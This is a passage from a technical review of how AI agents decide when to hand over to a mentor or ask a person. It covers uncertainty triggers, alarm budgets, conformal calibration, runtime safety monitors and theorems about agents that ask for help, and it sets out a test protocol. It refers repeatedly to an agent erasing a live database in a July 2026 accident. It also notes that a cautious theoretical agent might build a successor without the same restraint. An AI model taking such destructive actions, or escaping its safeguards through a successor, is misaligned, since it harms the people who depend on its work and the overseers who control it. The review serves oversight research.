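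Unfinished runs cause another problem. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, evaluating only completed runs left out 47% of the sample, and the missing runs were about three times as long as the completed ones. Raghu and colleagues' simplest remedy counts an unfinished run as a failure, which is pessimistic if some of those runs would have succeeded. Their more exact version estimates how often such runs would succeed if continued. Both methods assume that a fixed limit ended the run, which is false if a trigger stopped it because it looked likely to fail. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any such trigger while collecting test data, or correcting for the runs it stopped. Switching it off for dangerous tasks is safe only in a simulator.

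### Uncertainty that comes from outside the model

Some runs fail because the agent was given ambiguous or outdated information. A customer may ask to cancel "my order" when they have two, or a stock database may return yesterday's figures. The agent can then cancel the wrong order or sell an item that is out of stock, even if it was confident in every action and correct about everything it had seen. A better way of combining its step scores can't reveal these failures.

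Oh and colleagues tested whether an agent could estimate this kind of uncertainty from the probability it assigned to each of the customer's messages. Another language model played the customer, so they could compare the agent's probabilities with that model's own. The two differed considerably. A separate model, prompted to predict the customer's next message, often gave probabilities closer to the customer model's.

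The methods above mostly leave this source out. UProp assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, which is untrue of an unreliable tool. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the agent's actions, but their reruns also resampled the simulated customer's replies, so disagreement between runs could have come from the agent or the customer. Mao proposes reducing the agent's confidence when a tool's reply contradicts what the model expected. That might catch an unexpected error message, but it would miss an outdated figure that looks plausible.

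A clarifying question can settle an unclear request. For a doubtful tool result, Lin and colleagues suggest repeating the query or checking a second source. They also cite a study of safety-critical deployments in which stale data, unclear handovers between people and coordination delays contributed more than model error to several failures.

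## Setting the threshold and knowing what it guarantees

The cost rule gives a threshold only when the score is an accurate probability of error, which is true of few of the scores described so far. A builder can instead set a limit on needless interruptions, based on what people will tolerate, and choose a threshold that meets it. Statistical methods can guarantee that the trigger stays within this limit, and separate theoretical work proves that certain agents avoid disaster by asking a mentor. Both guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold for a frontier-scale agent.

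### The alarm budget

Suppose a trigger fires on 1% of sound steps. If its alarms are independent, a run of 100 sound steps escapes interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the trigger interrupts 63% of the runs that needed no help. To interrupt only a share r of sound runs with T steps, the false-alarm rate per step has to be

1 − (1 − r)^(1/T).

For 5% of 100-step runs, that is 0.051%, or one false alarm in about 1,950 sound steps.

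A threshold this strict misses more errors. Suppose the scores of sound and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, with wrong steps two standard deviations higher on average. The AUROC is then 0.92, better than most scores achieve on agents. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step catches 37% of the wrong steps, while one with a rate of 0.051% catches 10%.

In practice, alarms are rarely independent. Like errors, they may cluster in a few runs or spread across many, so a 1% alarm rate per step could interrupt anywhere from 1% to 100% of sound runs. A builder can avoid guessing this share by recording the highest uncertainty score in each sound run and choosing a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed.

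### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from past cases that limits how often it will fail on new ones. For example, if an agent picks from a short list of possible actions, its builder can set the threshold to allow a 10% chance of removing the right action from the list.

1. Collect 199 past decisions for which somebody has recorded the right action.
2. Score each decision as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action.
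3. Sort the scores and take number (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new decision, keep every action that scores 0.85 or less, which means every action with a probability of at least 15%.
5. Let the agent act if exactly one action is left, and ask the mentor otherwise.

If the new decision is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 180th smallest old score only if it lands in one of the top 20 places, which has a 10% chance of happening. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The same counting sets the threshold for the alarm budget. With 199 sound runs and a 5% budget, the threshold is the 190th smallest of the runs' highest scores.

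The 10% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets and over kinds of decision. With a particular set of 199 cases, the true miss rate will usually lie between 6% and 14%. If nine-tenths of decisions are routine and the rule never misses on them, it can miss on all the rest, which could be the destructive commands, and still meet its target.

Builders also have to check which error rate a method limits. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model answers and is wrong from the error rate among the answers it gives. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 10% by the first measure and 50% by the second.

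### A robot that asks

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models that plan for robots. Its system, KnowNo, mainly used PaLM 2-L, the largest model in Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. The model proposes four next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. If more than one option passes the threshold, a person chooses. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter should ask which one.

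For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on full sequences. They scored each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step, so one threshold covers the whole task. Labelling 400 such sequences took about four hours.

The table gives results from two experiments with real robots. The target rate for planning success was 75% in the sorting task and 85% in the kitchen. The simpler rule adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, which the researchers tuned so that the rule matched KnowNo's planning success.

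| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its targets and asked for help less often than the simpler rule did, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting runs. That rate would exceed any alarm budget for an agent meant to work alone. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, and the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

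A worse model leads to more questions without lowering accuracy. When GPT-3.5 was the kitchen planner, in a test without the robot, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of steps with a question rose from 67% to 86%.

### Watching a run as it unfolds

KnowNo needs a list of options and a record of the right one at each step. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, need only a score after each step and a record of which runs succeeded. They limit the chance that the alarm ever goes off during a successful run, however long it lasts. At each step t they compute

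Mₜ = probability of the scores so far in failing runs / probability of the scores so far in successful runs.

A classifier estimates this ratio from its predicted chance of success. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, so the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the classifier gives the current run a 50% chance. The run's odds of failure are then 1 to 1, and the ratio is 1 × 4 = 4. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give the threshold without further data. For a 5% budget, the threshold would be 1/0.05 = 20, which this run would reach if its estimated chance of success fell to 17%.

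Because the ratio is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from the highest ratios in past successful runs. Their guarantee then holds with high probability over the choice of calibration runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this guarantee as weaker than the exact one but able to catch more failures. At their settings, a 5% budget needs at least 116 successful runs, and with fewer the alarm never fires.

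The E-valuator paper tested two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 on mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, with a budget that allowed at most 40% of successful runs to be stopped by false alarms, stopping a run whenever its raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% and stopped 31%. Applying the highest-score threshold to the raw scores kept false alarms to 12% but caught only 36% of failures, so much of E-valuator's benefit came from the ratio. Recalibrating the scores step by step did not keep false alarms within budget. A 40% budget is far looser than most deployments could accept, and none of these tasks involved potentially destructive actions.

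### When calibration expires

All of these methods assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. Lin and colleagues note that agents interacting with an environment over many steps generally do not produce exchangeable data.

A changed task or a new version of the model breaks the assumption directly. The task changes, for instance, when an agent calibrated on test databases starts work on live ones. For a new version, suppose the old one gave the right action a probability of at least 15% in nine decisions out of ten, and further training makes the new one give 99% to its top-ranked action. When that action is wrong, the right one gets at most 1%, so only the wrong action meets the 15% threshold and the agent runs it without asking.

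Drift caused by the agent's own actions is harder to handle. Ren and colleagues calibrate on sequences in which every earlier step is correct. Their guarantee still holds because it counts a run as failed from the first missed step. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the trigger will fire later, when a mentor could still limit the damage. The trigger also changes the runs it monitors, since a handover at step 10 alters the agent's input at step 11.

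A builder can test whether scores have shifted since calibration, but testing after every case raises the alarm-budget problem again. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied this for automated judges of model output. A common check, repeated after each observation at the 5% level, raised a false alarm on 67% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 75% from another. A test designed for repeated use raised a false alarm on 3% and detected 83% to 100% of real changes, depending on the change.

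### What theorists have proved about asking a mentor

Conformal methods need past cases that resemble future ones. Other researchers have studied what an agent can guarantee in an environment it has never seen, where some mistakes are permanent.

The worst-case planner from the first section comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It considers the most probable worlds, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches β, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. It then draws a world from its beliefs and asks the mentor if the mentor's expected result in that world beats the chosen plan's worst case by more than a random margin. It also asks if every plan's worst case is zero.

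Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also bound the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause some event that has never happened, such as erasing a live database. The proof imagines a world identical to the real one until that event, after which reward is zero forever. No observation can rule this world out beforehand. If β is high enough, the agent keeps it in view and avoids the event or asks. The bound is

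(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the imagined world's prior relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a bound of 1% requires the agent to neglect no more than one part in 100 billion of its belief.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a simpler trigger in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a loss of L, and the agent hands over to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger a handover. They prove that the agent's shortfall against its best mentor grows more slowly than the length of the run, whereas Cohen and Hutter had no such rate. They also prove that, for a large enough L, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. Each bit added to the shortest program that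 recognises the event doubles the required L, and the limit on safety handovers rises in proportion to L. The agent cannot be computed, it avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent tries only to imitate a mentor. It keeps several plausible models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

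| | Run the command | Check the address | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor model A | 70% | 30% | |
| Mentor model B | 20% | 80% | |
| The agent | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If both models assigned 70% to one action and 30% to the other, the agent would never ask. The mentor's choice would still vary, but the agent would have no uncertainty about the probabilities. So the agent asks more often when its epistemic uncertainty about the mentor is higher. Cohen and colleagues prove that, provided the true mentor is among the models, the agent's questions become rare and events that are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the agent. In a simulation with about half a million models and 32,768 steps, the agent asked about 487 times on average and caused none of the failures it was meant to avoid.

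*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over worlds and begins with an impossibility result. Suppose situations fall into many groups, and the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. If an agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, it has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of disaster, but over a long run disaster becomes nearly certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

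They escape this result with two assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, in the sense of a finite VC or Littlestone dimension (two measures of how many patterns a class can fit). The finite-VC version also requires that inputs not be too concentrated. And advice has to carry over between similar situations:

|safety of the mentor's action here − safety of its action from a similar case| ≤ L × distance between the cases,

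where L is now a constant that limits how fast safety can change. The agent follows a learned policy, but asks when no past case with the same recommended action is close enough. As runs get longer, the share of steps with a question goes to zero, and so does the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that the agent's actions change permanently, which is closer to what agents face in practice. The prospects are worse without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can abstain but not ask for help, and proves that such an agent cannot learn to do well if every input is far from what it knows.

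### Do the assumptions fit a pretrained model?

| Assumption | Needed by | Large pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The true world is among the agent's hypotheses | Cohen and Hutter; Ebtekar and Cohen | Fails as stated, because the weights supply no list of worlds with probabilities |
| The true mentor is among the agent's hypotheses | Cohen and Hutter; Cohen and colleagues | Nobody can check this for a person |
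| The mentor's policy comes from a known, learnable class | Plaut and colleagues | Holds for a mentor that is a known type of network, but the class is enormous; nobody can check it for a person |
| Similar situations call for similar actions | Plaut and colleagues | Fails for commands that differ only in a database address, unless the distance measure separates them |
| The mentor avoids the disaster | All four, for safety in absolute terms | Partly testable, but no log is long enough to rule out rare disasters |

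Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds can be too loose to use. In Cohen and colleagues' simulation, if all models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step to about 10⁵⁰. Each term is at most 1 and there are 32,768 steps, so the sum could never exceed 32,768 anyway.

Plaut and colleagues' bound depends on n, the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. After a million steps, that share is 10% for one dimension and 99.9% for the 3,584 dimensions of a Qwen 2.5 7B hidden state. A guarantee for language models would need a much shorter description of each situation that still separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

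### Using the theorems to choose a score

In defence of theory, Cohen and Hutter suggest that practical approximations of pessimism may keep its benefits, and Ebtekar and Cohen argue that theory is needed to predict whether a good experimental result will generalise. A designer can also use a guarantee that holds under idealised conditions to decide which quantity to estimate.

The imitation result suggests using disagreement about what the mentor would do as the signal for asking. A builder could fine-tune several models on a mentor's past decisions and have the agent ask the mentor when their predictions diverge. If the models all predict that the mentor would accept any of ten column names, the agent doesn't need to ask, even though semantic entropy would be at its highest. But models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can all be wrong about the mentor in the same way, and an ensemble can't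 detect an error that all its members share. In the theorem's terms, the true mentor is then missing from the set.

Following Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, a developer could measure distance only to cases where the mentor chose the same action, rather than to all familiar cases. They could also borrow from pessimism by checking for actions without precedent. For example, before an agent writes to the live database, the software around it can check its logs for an earlier command that did so, and defer if there is none. This check doesn't require a probability from the model, and it might have stopped the July 2026 command if the agent had previously written only to test databases.

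None of these theorems gives a usable threshold for a language model. The builder has to either set one from recent complete runs and reset it whenever the model or the task changes, or learn it from what happens after handovers.

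## Testing whether handing over improves the outcome

A trigger can identify failing runs accurately and still make the agent's results worse. Some failures would happen even if a mentor took over, some handovers come after the damage is done, and others cause a run to fail that would have succeeded. A builder therefore has to measure both how accurately the score predicts failure and how handing over changes the outcome.

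### The value of intervening

The value of intervening at a step is the expected change in the final score:

value = expected final score if the mentor steps in − expected final score if the agent continues.

The improvement from handing over is the intervention advantage from the first section. The table gives invented success rates for an agent like the one in the July 2026 accident.

| Moment | Success if the agent continues | Success if the mentor steps in | Value |
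|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the command that erases the live database | 5% | 95% | +90 points |
| Just after that command | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| During a sound migration that the mentor doesn't know well | 95% | 85% | −10 points |

An accurate failure predictor gives the first two moments the same score, although a handover is useful in only one of them.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how common such pairs are in ALFWorld, using agents with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They replayed each run to a chosen point and then tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to an idealised expert, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibration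 doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found that a predictor led to better choices when they trained it on how well a handover would turn out instead of on whether the agent would fail. With the same features and type of model, the average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the mentor, a controller trained on handover outcomes handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while a trigger based on predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was a second attempt by the same model.

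### When help does harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple way to add up rescues and derailments. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it derails. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d).

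Suppose a trigger fires on half of the runs that would otherwise fail and a tenth of those that would otherwise succeed. If handing over saves 30% of the failing runs it interrupts and spoils 20% of the successful ones, it saves 15% of all failing runs (r) and spoils 2% of all successful runs (d). For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, the success rate rises by 1.4 points. For a better agent that fails 10%, it falls by 0.3 points. A trigger that helped one version of a model can therefore lower the next version's success rate, even if it detects failures just as well.

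In their experiments, a small model predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to its context. On HotpotQA, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 percentage points. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed more than 80% of tasks, the best version of the intervention raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

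Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d from a pilot of 50 tasks before deploying a trigger. In their ALFWorld pilot, the failure rate was 89%, above the threshold of 82%, which correctly predicted a gain. But at that rate an agent succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, far too few to measure d well. Rerunning the agent without any intervention would also turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures, so r and d partly measure chance. In these experiments the same agent stayed in control after every alarm, so the harm may also be smaller with a real mentor.

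### Handing single steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* tests an actual handover from a small model to a larger one. At each step, the small model writes its reasoning, then chooses an action. The trigger uses only the probabilities of the action because they predicted errors better than those of the reasoning. In 100 ALFWorld runs by Qwen3-80B, GPT-5.2 judged 856 of 2,411 steps to be wrong. Scores computed from the action separated these steps from the rest with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for scores computed from the reasoning. After a handover, the larger model reasons from scratch about that one step, and the small model then resumes. The researchers set the threshold so that the larger model would take over about five times per run.

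The table shows results for Qwen3-80B on 400 ALFWorld tasks. The trigger uses perplexity, which here means the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens. Costs cover running all the models involved.

| Who takes the steps | Success, GPT-5.2 as mentor | Cost | Success, Qwen3-480B as mentor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9 | 68.3% | $9 |
| Mentor at random steps | 77.0% | $14 | 76.0% | $14 |
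| Mentor at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16 | 79.0% | $15 |
| Mentor at every step | 78.3% | about $45 | 79.3% | $52 |

Handing over about 15% of the steps to the larger model matched that model's success rate at roughly a third of its cost. The savings depend on the price of the small model, and were only about a third with Llama 3.3 70B, which cost $29 by itself. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, deferring to GPT-5.2 raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

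The evidence that a stronger model helps is clearer than the evidence that uncertainty is a good way to choose when to call it. Random handovers produced about 70% of the improvement on ALFWorld, and the remaining gap of 3 to 4 points is about one standard error. But uncertainty beat random choice in every pairing of models in both environments, so the advantage is probably real but small. Most handovers on ALFWorld came late in the run, after the small model had already got into trouble. A rule that called the stronger model after a fixed number of steps might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

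### Intervening at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of help at every step instead of only where a trigger fired. They recorded 1,864 runs by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They then returned to every step except the last, gave the agent one of four kinds of help and let it finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations. The value of help of kind m at step t is

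Δ(m, t) = final score with that help − final score of the original run.

A run that had already succeeded has the full score, so help can only leave it unchanged or lower it.

A classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores over a whole AppWorld run detected failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But help at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the kind of help.

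Uncertainty was much worse at finding the right step for help. Within each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and compared that ranking with one based on how much help at each step improved the outcome. P(True), applied to each action, was the best signal. For one kind of help, its median rank correlation with the measured gain was 0.15, and every signal had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs. P(True) was also among the worst signals at detecting failure in Gemma's runs, so a builder who chose a signal by its AUROC for failures would probably have rejected it.

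The best step for help can differ from the step where a run goes wrong. In recoverable AppWorld runs, help worked best around the middle, while the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third. Different kinds of help also worked at different steps, with rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19 between the kinds.

### A learned monitor compared with simpler triggers

Li and colleagues used these measurements to train a monitor called VoS, short for Value of Steering. It uses all 14 uncertainty scores and the step number to predict the value of helping at each step, and it intervenes at most once per run. Its threshold is a form of alarm budget that limits the share of successful runs the monitor interrupts. The researchers chose this limit, between 5% and 30%, on the training runs. The offline version analyzes the finished run and rolls it back to the most promising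 step, while the online version has to decide as the run unfolds.

Across 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and version, the monitor raised the score by 7.8 points on average. The next table gives results for the online version, which is closer to a deferral trigger. "Always" means helping once in every run, at a step chosen from the training runs. The five existing triggers include the one from ReDAct and two that also learn from past runs. All figures are percentages on each benchmark's own scale.

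| Benchmark and agent | No help | Always | ReDAct's trigger | Best of five existing triggers | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | Above 69.0 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 55.6 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
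| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The monitor beat doing nothing in every row, but the gains varied widely. Nearly half of the total gain over the 12 combinations came from Qwen on ALFWorld, where helping every run at a fixed step achieved most of the online improvement. On AppWorld, the same fixed rule lowered Qwen's score by almost 10 points. The monitor beat the best existing trigger by about 1.2 points on average online, compared with about 4.5 points offline. This comparison favors the existing triggers, because a builder would not know in advance which of the five was best.

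Part of the gain came from getting a second attempt. Li and colleagues also returned runs to the same steps and continued them without help. After they subtracted the effect of these reruns, the monitor's offline gain for Gemma on ALFWorld fell from 10.7 points to 5.0, and its online gain for Qwen on AppWorld disappeared. The monitor remained the best policy in 10 of the 12 combinations.

The type of help also made a large difference. The table gives Gemma's online gain in points when the researchers trained a separate monitor for each type.

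| Help | What the agent receives | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | A diagnosis and next steps, written with a list of common failures | 4.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stronger model | One action chosen by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Critic | A critique and a corrected action, after checks in a copy of the environment | 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Reflection | Its own review of progress towards the goal | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

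The stronger model is the closest of the four to a mentor, but it helped less than guidance written by the agent's own model. One action from the stronger model may be too little, since ReDAct's larger model took about five steps per run. However, in a separate AppWorld experiment that allowed up to five interventions, the first intervention produced at least 70% of the best gain for every method that improved the score.

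The agents had only 31 billion and 35 billion parameters, and none of the mentors was a person. The monitor needs token probabilities and thousands of reruns for each agent, task and type of help. A developer can do those reruns in a simulator but not on a live database. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show whether the monitor would prevent a rare and very harmful action.

### Asking a person what they want

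A human mentor often knows what the user meant, which no larger model does. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that a single confidence score mixes uncertainty about which action to take with uncertainty about what the user wants. An agent told to buy a particular black leather wallet may be unsure which search result fits, but it doesn't need to ask the user. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be sure that its next click will lead to a shirt, but it does need to ask, because it doesn't know which colour or size the user wants.

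At each step, his method has the agent state its confidence in the action and rate how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1. If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask a clarifying question. He tested this with five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the requests lacked a detail. He scored the questions by F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that prompted one. On ALFWorld, the average F1 was 0.68 with the two separate ratings and 0.39 with a single confidence score.

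The comparison with a single score makes the method look better than it is. An agent that asked about every request would be right half of the time and miss no request that needed a question, for an F1 of about 0.67. The two-number method barely beat that on ALFWorld and fell well short on WebShop, with an average of 0.46. Using two numbers instead of one may also have made the agents worse at their tasks. Across five benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with the single score and 27.0% with the two numbers. Matsnev attributes this to the extra instructions taking up reasoning that the task needed, but a difference this small could partly be chance.

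Training may work better than prompting. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's predictions, and ties the first kind to specific parameters of the agent's tools. According to Matsnev, training a 3-billion-parameter model in this framework raised its accuracy at deciding when to ask from 36.5% to 65.2%.

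Studies show that coding agents can get better results by asking questions. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed details from the descriptions of real software bugs. A system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with separate agents for detecting missing information and writing code, fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. The system with separate agents asked few questions about simple bugs and more about complex ones. But *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), which uses paid freelance jobs, nine frontier models wrote better software after asking the client questions, but not as good as when they were given complete requirements.

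### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer also depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent would have asked. The table gives the share of tasks that models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair.

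| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Source of the data, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal halfway through helped little, because the agent had already built on the wrong one. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer near the end helped considerably, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite. The results therefore support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that late answers are worse than none only in some cases. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 pairs of model and task, so the exact values are uncertain.

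They also ran three models in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks, letting them ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. That is late for a question about the goal, which belongs at the start, before the agent has done much work. A trigger that waits for uncertainty to build up during a run would have the same problem.

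### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company, the study found that Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

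Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), collect test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Uncertainty about what the user wanted therefore seems to have prompted more stops than the risk of an action. But the categories overlap, since an agent may offer a choice because one option is dangerous. They also describe only what Claude asked, so they don't show that any internal measure of uncertainty triggered the question.

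Claude Code's default settings also affect these figures, because a person must approve each action and the agent has less need to raise risks itself. New users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, so this safeguard weakens with use. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study didn't measure whether the stops improved the work.

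### A test protocol

A builder can test a trigger by comparing it with simpler policies on the same tasks, such as calling the mentor at random or based on the step number. These two policies should call the mentor as often as the trigger does.

| Policy to compare | What a tie with the trigger would suggest |
|---|---|
| Never ask | The handovers don't help overall |
| Always ask | The mentor is useful, but the score adds nothing |
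| Ask at random steps | The score chooses no better than chance |
| Ask by step number | The trigger mostly detects runs that have gone on too long |
| Rerun from the same step without help | The benefit comes from a second attempt, not from the mentor |

The test needs a simulator that can return to an earlier step. From each step where the trigger fires, the builder runs the rest of the task several times with the mentor and several times without. The mentor should be the one used in deployment, under the same time limits, because an idealised expert will make the trigger look better. The builder should also replay some steps where the trigger didn't fire, to estimate how many useful handovers it missed.

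Evaluations should separately report how many runs the trigger derails that would otherwise have succeeded. A gain of 2 points could mean that the trigger rescued 2% of the runs and derailed none, or that it rescued 12% and derailed 10%. The second trigger is much riskier to deploy on an agent that fails less often. Evaluations should also count severe errors separately, because one erased database can outweigh many completed tasks.

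Handing over takes the mentor's time, delays the run and uses extra computation. If a trigger makes 180 handovers in 1,000 runs and adds 14 successes, it makes about 13 handovers for each extra success. That ratio may be acceptable if the mentor is a larger model and far too high if the mentor is an engineer.

The builder should group the results by how long each task runs without a handover, because a handover can change a run's length. Help may make more difference in long runs, where errors have time to spread, or less if it arrives too late. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a failure predictor may recognise only which tasks are hard. It recommends comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, and judging each response to an alarm by whether it fixes the failure, with the same number of attempts for each response. A stronger mentor may solve a hard task,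 while a restart may be enough after an unlucky run.

Small tests can't reliably detect small differences between policies. If two policies each succeed about 75% of the time on separate sets of 400 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Each policy would need about 940 tasks for a 4-point difference to equal two standard errors. Running both policies on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

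After deployment, the builder can no longer see both outcomes of the same run. For actions that are easy to undo, the system can hand over in a random half of the cases where the trigger fires and let the agent continue in the rest. The difference in outcomes estimates the value of those handovers. For destructive actions, that evidence has to come from the simulator.
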